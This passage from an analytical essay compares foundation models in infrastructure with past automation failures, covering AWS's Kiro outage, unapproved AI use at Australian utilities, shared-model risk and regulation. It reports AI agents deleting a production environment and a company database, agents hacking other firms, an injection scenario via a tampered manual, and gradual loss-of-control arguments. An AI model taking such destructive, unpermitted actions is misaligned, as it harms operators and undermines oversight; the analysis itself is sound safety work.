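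A utility can avoid much of the problem by keeping good records. If it saves the model version, all the model's inputs, every command the model issued and the model's permissions, investigators can establish what happened without rerunning anything. They may still not know why the model issued a particular command, but for many purposes they don't need to, since the utility can block a dangerous command without knowing the reason for it.

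Such records seem to be uncommon. Geller (2026) reports in *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* that three-quarters of the organisations in a June 2026 survey said they did not fully oversee what AI agents and other AI tools do with their user accounts. The survey covered organisations generally, so utilities may do better or worse.

### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service that shows Amazon Web Services customers their spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported two months later that an AI agent had caused the interruption, and Amazon published a rebuttal the same week.

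GeekWire reports both accounts of the interruption. Four people told the newspaper that it lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. They said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

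Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Someone had incorrectly set up a role (a set of permissions), and Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a person typing commands. It describes the event as brief and extremely limited. Only one service in one of its 39 regions failed, and no customer contacted the company about it.

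These accounts conflict less than the argument suggests. Permissions determine what an agent can do, but the agent still chooses among the permitted actions, so the misconfigured role may have made the outage possible and Kiro's decision may have caused it. Amazon addressed the permissions in its statement but didn't say whether Kiro deleted anything. An engineer with the same excessive permissions could also have deleted the environment, but would probably have hesitated before removing something customers were using.

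It is hard to say more than that because the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon, which sells Kiro to customers, has a strong interest in blaming something else. Quinn (2026), an outside commentator, argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon's communications had moved from "informing" to "coping". The public has no independent investigation to rely on, as with the much larger AWS outage two months earlier.

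Amazon's remedy was sensible whichever account is right. The company now requires a second person to review access to live production systems, whether or not the engineer uses AI. Knight Capital lacked a very similar check in 2012, when nobody reviewed the technician's work on its eight servers.

The outage also shows that the AI label attracts publicity. The trading errors that Gupta and colleagues found were missing from the incident databases they checked, whereas this failure of a single billing tool appears in at least two. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) carefully reports what each side alleges. The OECD's software-generated *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) is less careful. It counts at least two AWS outages, although Amazon says the second event happened elsewhere in the company. It also calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", although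 the Financial Times' sources said that engineers had allowed them.

### When advice is enough to cause trouble

Amazon faced similar questions in March 2026, this time about outages at its online shop. Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems let one engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have, and that this cause was unrelated to AI.

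This tool only gave advice, and a person made the decision. That didn't help, because the person had no better source of information at hand or didn't check it. Old documentation can mislead people without AI, but somebody who opens a wiki page may see that it is five years old, and a confidently worded summary can hide its age. Keeping a person in charge protects a system only if that person has some other way to notice that the advice is wrong.

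In both cases, Amazon attributed the error to its own staff. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although Amazon also admitted weaknesses in its systems and changed its procedures.

In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then produced an apology, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). That is slow compared with a trading program, but it leaves a supervisor very little time to read, understand and stop a command. Requiring approval before any deletion would be more reliable than having a person watch the screen.

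Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for AI, so it benefits from alarm about agents. The count doesn't measure how risky agents are, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed without doing damage, or how often people with the same permissions make similar mistakes.

### Aviation and air traffic control

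Aviation is the sector where foundation models are furthest from the controls. Neither the FAA nor EASA has approved one to fly an airliner. In 2025 the FAA said it was using machine learning and language models to search incident reports for signs of danger. Language models suit this task because pilots and controllers describe similar events in very different words, and an analyst can read the original report before acting.

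In Britain, the air traffic service NATS and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, have been training AI agents to direct aircraft in a simulation of the country's airspace. The obvious next step is to run the agents alongside real controllers without letting them issue instructions. This would show how often the agents' decisions differ from the controllers', but not how controllers would behave after years of watching agents that are nearly always right.

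EASA has so far excluded the most difficult cases, which are the more autonomous systems and those that keep learning in service. Even a foundation model that only assisted pilots and had stopped learning would have trouble meeting EASA's requirement for representative training data. A developer can make a set of runway pictures representative by collecting them in every kind of weather, but it can't easily do the same for the data behind a model that another company trained on a large part of the internet.

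### Unapproved use and features that arrive by update

Staff at infrastructure operators often open a foundation model in a browser without their employer having decided to adopt one. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. All the organisations reported unapproved use of AI except one, which had blocked unapproved tools early on. One interviewee estimated that 80 or 90% of people were using unapproved tools.

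Staff mostly wanted help with drafting, summarising and research, for example on complicated regulations. Some asked for help with code. Others uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions, and at one organisation the uploaded material included personal information. Several managers thought the incidents were minor, and the researchers found no major ones. One manager said that the most sensitive systems were locked down and that only a few well-trained people could reach them.

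The interviewees reported no unapproved agents and no use in safety-critical tasks, but they were mainly senior people describing what they knew about, and several said they couldn't see what staff did on personal devices. In one case, employees had been building their own tools to search company documents, and the interviewee found out only when they wanted to share them. An agent used by only one person might go unnoticed.

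Some operators also found that suppliers were switching on AI features in software the operators had already approved. Staff then used an approved program, with data they were allowed to see, in a way that nobody had assessed. A company that reviews software only when buying it will miss this. The FAA had a comparable problem with MCAS, which became much more powerful after Boeing had written the system's safety assessment.

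Banning the tools has worked less well than one might expect. The only one every organisation blocked was the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, after government advice. Many managers preferred to monitor use and offer an approved alternative, because they feared a general ban would push people onto their own phones. Monitoring also creates work, because somebody has to decide which alerts matter. One organisation's software for detecting data leaks raised more than 1,300 in a month, or over 40 a day.

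Slow planning and caution about official adoption have also led to a good deal of unapproved use, which leaves fewer records. One interviewee pointed out that an organisation with a five-year planning cycle can't adopt a new technology quickly enough to benefit from it, while an employee can get a chatbot in minutes.

### AI-written code in conventional controllers

A model can also affect a control system without being installed in it. Siemens sells an assistant that drafts programs for industrial controllers, the small computers that operate equipment such as pumps and valves. An engineer checks the draft and loads it into the controller, which then follows fixed rules like any other controller.

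The finished program would probably not count as AI under the EU's definition, but existing tests work either way, because engineers can trace and test it like any other conventional program. If they do this properly, it hardly matters whether a person or a machine wrote the code.

Engineers might check code less carefully when a model drafts it. Reviewing code is duller than writing it, and a reviewer who has approved a hundred good drafts may only glance at the next one. If many engineers ask the same model for the same function, they may also put the same mistake into equipment from different manufacturers. Operators who buy from several manufacturers to avoid a common-cause failure would then be less protected than they think.

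It is unclear how much of this code is already running. Developers at the Australian operators used AI to help write and debug code, but Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe this use as occasional and exploratory rather than critical to live systems. An inventory of AI systems could easily miss such code, because the AI that helped write it is not part of the running controller.

### A few suppliers, and what happens when they fail

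The Australian interviewees named tools from a few companies. ChatGPT was the most common unapproved tool, people used Claude for code and Gemini for research, and the usual approved alternative was Microsoft Copilot. One interviewee reminded colleagues who preferred ChatGPT or Claude that they could turn on some of those models inside Copilot. An organisation may therefore replace several unapproved tools with one approved tool and still depend on the same model companies.

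The wider business market also appears concentrated. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the market for language models that companies build into their own software. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which it ranked first, so its ranking deserves more caution than its estimate of the combined share. No comparable figure exists for infrastructure operators alone.

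On 10 June 2025, many requests to ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed or slowed down for more than ten hours after a routine update disconnected some of the company's servers from its network. Customers with a second supplier could have switched to it.

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, blocked much of its traffic for about three hours. A configuration file had grown too large for the software that read it. ChatGPT and Claude both became unavailable to many users, although neither model had malfunctioned. Switching between the two would not necessarily have helped, even though they come from competing companies. Customers who reached the models by a route that avoided Cloudflare had a better chance of keeping access.

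During an outage, some users switch to another model, some do the work themselves and others wait, so reports of errors and recovery times don't show how much people depended on the service. The accounting researchers Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found a more revealing measure in US share trading, which fell during earlier ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with fresh news. The drop suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to make trading decisions and did not immediately replace it.

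Nothing similar exists for utilities or airlines. For now a chatbot outage would mostly delay their paperwork, because the older software that balances grids and flies aircraft doesn't need a language model. New York could start to measure the dependence if its twice-yearly reports listed the supplier and model behind each use. The commission could then see whether a single outage would affect one utility or most of them.

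## What the earlier cases predict for foundation models

The nine failures compared earlier are useful for predicting how automation fails and when rules follow. They are a poor guide to how often it fails, because they became famous for their severity. Five predictions about foundation models follow fairly directly from these cases. A sixth, about many operators sharing one model, extrapolates from weaker evidence in them. Each prediction is paired with an observation that would refute it, because it is easy to find a pattern in old cases and then wrongly see it in new ones.

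### Entry through advice and optimisation

Foundation models will probably enter infrastructure mainly in advisory and optimising roles, which high-risk rules do not cover. The closest case is forecasting power grid imbalances, which the European Commission's draft does not class as high-risk even though operators and traders act on the forecasts. FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003 also only informed people.

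Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, suggest full automation for jobs where a person is too slow to help, such as balancing a smart grid within milliseconds. Large language models are usually too slow for these jobs as well, which also suggests that they will tend to start with desk work.

That work can still matter a great deal. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, imagine a grid operator whose AI assistant searches manuals, incident tickets and notes on the layout of the grid. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The person on duty, tired and short of time, accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure. Such an assistant might well stay outside the high-risk class because a person makes the decision.

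The prediction would be wrong if suppliers registered most of these tools as high-risk once the EU's duties apply in December 2027, or if direct control of equipment became the first common use.

### Dependence before designation

A useful prediction is that regulators will designate a model company as critical only after a damaging failure. Predicting that they will do so only after an industry has come to depend on the company is less useful, because the criteria for designation measure dependence and the prediction could hardly fail. In Britain, the designation of cloud companies followed a failure. Regulators received their powers in 2023, according to Morrison Foerster, but the first designations came only after the AWS outage.

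No dedicated model developer was on either the EU or the British list of critical suppliers by early December 2026. The EU's 19 suppliers do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Britain added five companies in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing its total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Google, which develops foundation models, is on both lists, but as a cloud provider. British oversight covers only specific services, so it does not automatically extend to every model a designated company sells.

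The EU may soon break the pattern. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs oversight for the three European financial authorities, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. There is no timetable. In Britain, a parliamentary committee had recommended in January that the Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers that finance depends on, according to Lewis Silkin.

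The stronger version of the prediction will be wrong for finance if the EU designates OpenAI or Anthropic before a failure of their models interrupts essential financial services.

### Interactions and handovers

Serious failures involving foundation models will come more often from interactions between systems, or from handovers to people, than from one wrong output. In the flash crash and the Iberian blackout, most of the automation did what its owners intended. On Air France 447, the faulty speed readings lasted about a minute at most, and the crew lost control of a flyable aircraft.

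Sorting failures into these categories can be difficult. Because of a typing error, a 2024 earnings report from the ride-hailing company Lyft forecast that a measure of profitability would rise by 500 basis points instead of 50. Trading algorithms quickly bought the shares, which rose 60% in after-hours trading, according to *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024). The failure began with one wrong number and grew because many programs reacted to it.

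An investigator who looks hard enough can find an interaction behind almost any accident, so a fair test of the prediction needs a rule set in advance. One possible rule is to attribute a failure to a single wrong output only if that output would have caused the same harm with every other system working as designed and every person following procedure. If most serious failures of foundation models in infrastructure over the next ten years met that test, the prediction would be wrong.

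There is little evidence either way so far. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack or defence and only 23 with failures spreading between systems. They say this is because such failures are hard to observe, which seems right, but with so few sources the argument still rests mainly on evidence from older technology.

### Rules after accidents

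Binding rules for foundation models will follow accidents, one sector at a time. Enforceable grid standards followed the 2003 blackout, and a new aircraft certification law followed the 737 MAX crashes.

An early attempt to regulate before an accident failed. In 2023 Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, warned that after a future financial crisis, people might find that too many firms had relied on one model or one source of data. That July the SEC proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to address conflicts of interest in their use of predictive software. Frazier reports that more than a dozen members of Congress complained that the proposal's definition would cover technologies as ordinary as spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025.

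But for model developers the prediction is already partly wrong. The EU AI Act has placed duties on companies that develop general-purpose models since August 2025, and no infrastructure accident prompted them. Enforcement still began only after an incident, as it had with Knight Capital. Constantin (2026) reports from Euronews, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the EU's AI Office began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. Formal proceedings could open in December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

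The prediction has held up better for the companies that use the models. It would fail if several infrastructure sectors adopted binding rules on how operators may use foundation models before any of those sectors had a serious accident with one. New York's order to its utilities is a step in that direction, but it only requires reporting. American and European regulators have also been asking banks about AI agents and about their plans for recovering from cyberattacks, according to *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026). Banks tend to take a supervisor's questions seriously, even though they aren't rules.

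### Loss of manual skill

Staff will gradually lose the ability to do the work without the model. Bainbridge predicted this for process plants, and the copilots of Air France 447 had never practised flying by hand at high altitude.

People who rely on language models may lose skill at reading, diagnosing and writing, which they also need to spot mistakes in the model's output. A pilot who is out of practice at flying by hand can still read an altimeter, but an engineer who no longer reads outage reports may not recognise a bad summary of one. Losing these skills would therefore weaken people's ability to supervise the model as well as their ability to work without it.

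An operator could test this prediction by switching the tool off without warning for one day each year and comparing staff's speed and errors with their performance before they had it. If they did just as well after five years, the prediction would be wrong for that task. The operator would have to measure their performance before introducing the tool, which is easy to forget during a busy installation.

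### Common-cause failure through shared models

The earlier cases also give some reason to think that many operators could fail together because they use the same model. Ice blocked all three of Air France 447's airspeed probes, and FirstEnergy's backup server took over all the primary server's programs, including the stalled one. These common-cause failures each occurred within a single aircraft or company, but a foundation model can be shared by companies that are otherwise unconnected.

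Reliability engineers estimate this risk with the beta-factor method, which dates from work on nuclear plants in the 1970s. It divides each unit's chance of failure, Q, into two parts:

own failures = (1 − β) × Q

shared failures = β × Q

Here β (beta) is the fraction of a unit's failures that it shares with the others. The method assumes that a shared failure disables all the units at once.

Suppose that 20 operators each have a 1% chance of failing on any day. If they fail independently, the chance that ten fail on the same day is the number of ways to choose ten operators out of 20, multiplied by the chance that those ten fail and the others don't:

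184,756 × 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵

The chance of more than ten adds almost nothing. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the chance that all fail together is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Chance per day that ten or more fail | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6 trillion years |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 274 years |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 27 years |
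| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 200 days |

Even a tiny fraction of shared failures matters more than all the independent failures put together. It also limits what individual operators can achieve. If each operator halved its chance of failure, the chance of all of them failing independently at the same time would fall about a thousandfold, but the chance of a shared failure would only halve.

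According to Frazier, the economist Tyler Cowen answered Gensler that more AI could make crashes less likely, because the number of models would grow and firms would trade in more varied ways. The same arithmetic supports this in part. If the 20 operators divide equally between two suppliers that fail independently, and β is still 10%, all 20 fail together on only one day in a million. But either supplier can now take down ten operators, so a failure of ten or more becomes twice as likely. With four suppliers, ten or more operators fail together only if at least two suppliers do, which happens on about 6 days in a million. These figures assume that the suppliers have no shared dependencies, but ChatGPT and Claude both depended on Cloudflare when it failed.

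Nobody knows β for foundation models. Suppliers and other third parties caused a third of the technology failures recorded in the first annual report under the EU's resilience law for finance (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report show*). That figure may hint at β but doesn't estimate it, because a supplier can fail one customer without affecting the rest. Operators would also struggle to work out their own exposure, because tools for listing everything an AI system depends on are still immature, according to Thapa and colleagues.

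The method treats all failures alike, although a wrong answer, unlike an outage, may not be obvious. Operators would get the same wrong answer only if they asked similar questions, so this kind of shared failure may be rarer than a shared outage, but it could also last much longer before anyone notices.

A government can cause a shared failure too. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models offline days after launching them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Few customers can have depended on the models by then. A similar order a year after launch could have interrupted work at many companies on the same day.

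This prediction would be wrong if widely used models had several long outages over the next few years and operators' records showed that hardly any operators had to reduce their service.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the old systems took in a few kinds of measurement, so engineers could list the combinations that mattered. Foundation models accept almost any text, and many also accept images, so testers can only try a sample of the possible inputs. It is hard to know whether that sample resembles what staff will type in an emergency. Unlike a relay's measurements, text can also contain instructions, so somebody who can edit a manual may be able to redirect an assistant that reads it.

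It is also difficult to specify what a foundation model should do. MCAS met its requirements, and investigators could show that those requirements were unsafe, but nobody can write a complete set of requirements for giving good advice about a power failure.

Control over updates is another difference. A relay keeps its settings until its owner changes them, and airlines could reinstall the A320's previous software within hours. A company using a model on the supplier's servers has to accept the supplier's timetable for changing or retiring it, and may have tested a version that no longer exists.

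These differences mostly make foundation models look riskier than the older systems, but the models' generality could also help. Several of the earlier failures happened because a rule was too narrow for the situation, as with Air France 447's stall warning and the relay on the overloaded line in Ohio. A model that uses many kinds of evidence might have identified the stall or the overload. Sharma and Pursiainen are sceptical because conditions in a crisis differ from those in the training data. Realistic emergency exercises could test whether such a model would help.

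The most serious objection to the comparison is that foundation models are already called AI and already regulated. People could overlook relays and MCAS because hardly anyone thought of them as AI. The EU is investigating two of the leading model developers. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, O'Brien notes. By October, Conner (2026) had called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and pointed out that the government had not published the framework or made clear which models it covers.

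The prediction that foundation models will escape AI-specific scrutiny has failed for the companies that develop them, but it may still hold for the use of their models inside infrastructure. The American vetting is about national security, and lawyers dispute how far the EU AI Act reaches. A model could pass both American and EU scrutiny and then become part of a utility's planning tool that falls outside the Act's high-risk class. Aviation regulators approve engines separately from aircraft, but they still examine how an aircraft uses its engines. For many uses of foundation models in infrastructure, nobody is yet required to examine how the model is used.

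### Gradual loss of control, or a normal technology

Some researchers think dependence on AI could permanently end human control without any single dramatic accident. Andrew Critch describes one route in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies automate their management as well as their production, and the most automated ones outcompete the rest. They trade more and more with each other, too quickly for people to follow. By the time people realise that this web of companies no longer serves them, they rely on it for basic needs and cannot stop it.

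Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a more general mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplied most of these, the pressure to serve people would weaken, even if no AI system ever turned against its owner. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on their citizens. If people lost influence in one area, they could also lose it faster in others. For instance, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to shape the law.

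In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They think companies have good reason to keep AI under control, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. They also expect people to spend more and more of their working time supervising AI.

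The history of embedded automation partly supports each side. Utilities have been cautious about foundation models, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, although some cloud companies have been much less cautious with agents. People also redesigned several of the old systems after society could no longer do without them. Congress and regulators changed the rules for the grid, Boeing rewrote MCAS, and American exchanges now limit how far a share price can move. These changes are a good reason not to equate dependence with loss of control.

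Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing about incentives and supervision. Self-interest did not save Knight Capital, and it gave PCCW little reason to check Pakistan Telecom's routes. If much of people's future work is supervising AI, they will be doing the kind of job that Bainbridge found people do badly. The earlier cases offer more support for the fail-safes and circuit breakers that Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, which do not rely on anyone's attention.

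The earlier cases cannot test the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because automating the grid never made utilities independent of their customers or governments independent of voters. Both still had to respond to blackouts. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this response could weaken. One sign of this would be legislators repeatedly trying to make companies give up or redesign a profitable AI system after an accident, and finding that nobody could still run the service any other way. If accidents keep leading to corrections, even slow ones, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will look more plausible.

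The agents that hacked four companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, do not fit either account neatly. None of the trading programs or relays in the earlier cases broke into another company, so the hacks make it harder to treat control of AI agents as an ordinary engineering problem. But the hacks were also a visible failure that quickly drew in regulators, unlike the slow process that Critch and Kulveit describe.

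### Which safeguards carry over

Hard limits outside the model carry over best to foundation models, because they work whether or not anyone understands the model. Sharma and Pursiainen cite international guidance on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that don't use AI. Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI assistants and agents, with narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a way to undo changes and human approval for some actions.

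A limit has to cover the total as well as each step. An agent that may change a generator's output by at most 10 megawatts at a time can still change it by 200 megawatts in 20 steps, much as Knight's router sent millions of small orders. Limits also do little to prevent bad advice, since no simple threshold separates a misleading summary from a correct one. If many operators set similar limits, their systems may all stop together, as generators did in Spain.

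Pausing a system works when it is safe to stop. An exchange can stop trading for five minutes, and a company can usually stop an agent that is editing documents, but a grid operator can't pause the grid. A pause also needs a trigger, and while an exchange can use public share prices, nobody publishes a live measure of how often a model is wrong. Switching off a model that many operators share would itself be a common-cause failure, so a supplier that wants to be able to pause its model needs customers who can manage without the model.

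Staged release limits how many people a new fault can reach. In June 2026 OpenAI offered a new model only to customers whom the US government had approved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 returned that month to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Starting with defenders and infrastructure providers made sense for fixing security flaws before attackers found them, but it is the reverse of the FAA's plan for AI in aviation, which starts where failure would do little harm. A short trial is also unlikely to reveal rare faults. If a shared failure occurs on average once in 1,000 days, a 30-day trial has only about a 3% chance of catching it, unless testers find a way to provoke it.

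Independent accident investigation, which the AWS and Facebook outages lacked, would work well for foundation models if somebody had the authority to do it. That authority would matter because the supplier of a hosted model may hold much of the evidence. The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic differs from an accident investigation because it could end in a fine, and a company that expects a fine has a reason to disclose as little as it can. In aviation, separate investigators establish what happened without deciding who should pay.

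Supplier designation would let financial regulators question model companies directly. Under the EU's law, regulators can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations, according to Business Quarter. They could ask how a company tests updates and how long its customers would have to switch if it withdrew a model. However, the FCA stresses that designation in Britain isn't the same as authorisation, so a designated company would not need permission to release a new model. As with cloud computing, customers outside finance would benefit only indirectly.

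Lists of suppliers may also go out of date quickly, since a business can change models much more easily than it can move its data to another cloud. Britain's process for listing a supplier starts with a recommendation from the regulators, followed by talks with the supplier and a review of the evidence. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties* also describes how to remove a company from the list, which the government may need to do more often for AI than for cloud computing.

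Training staff to take over manually protects against the widest range of failures, including ones nobody has thought of. Facebook's drills helped it recover from an outage it had never rehearsed. Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulations and exercises, partly because stress and too much information impair judgement in a crisis.

Keeping trained staff isn't enough if the model has also increased the amount of work. Suppose a model summarises 500 outage reports a day, and a trained person needs ten minutes for each. Doing this by hand would take 83 hours, or more than ten people working a full day. An operator that has kept two such people needs to decide in advance which reports they will read first, and which parts of the service it will reduce while the other reports wait.
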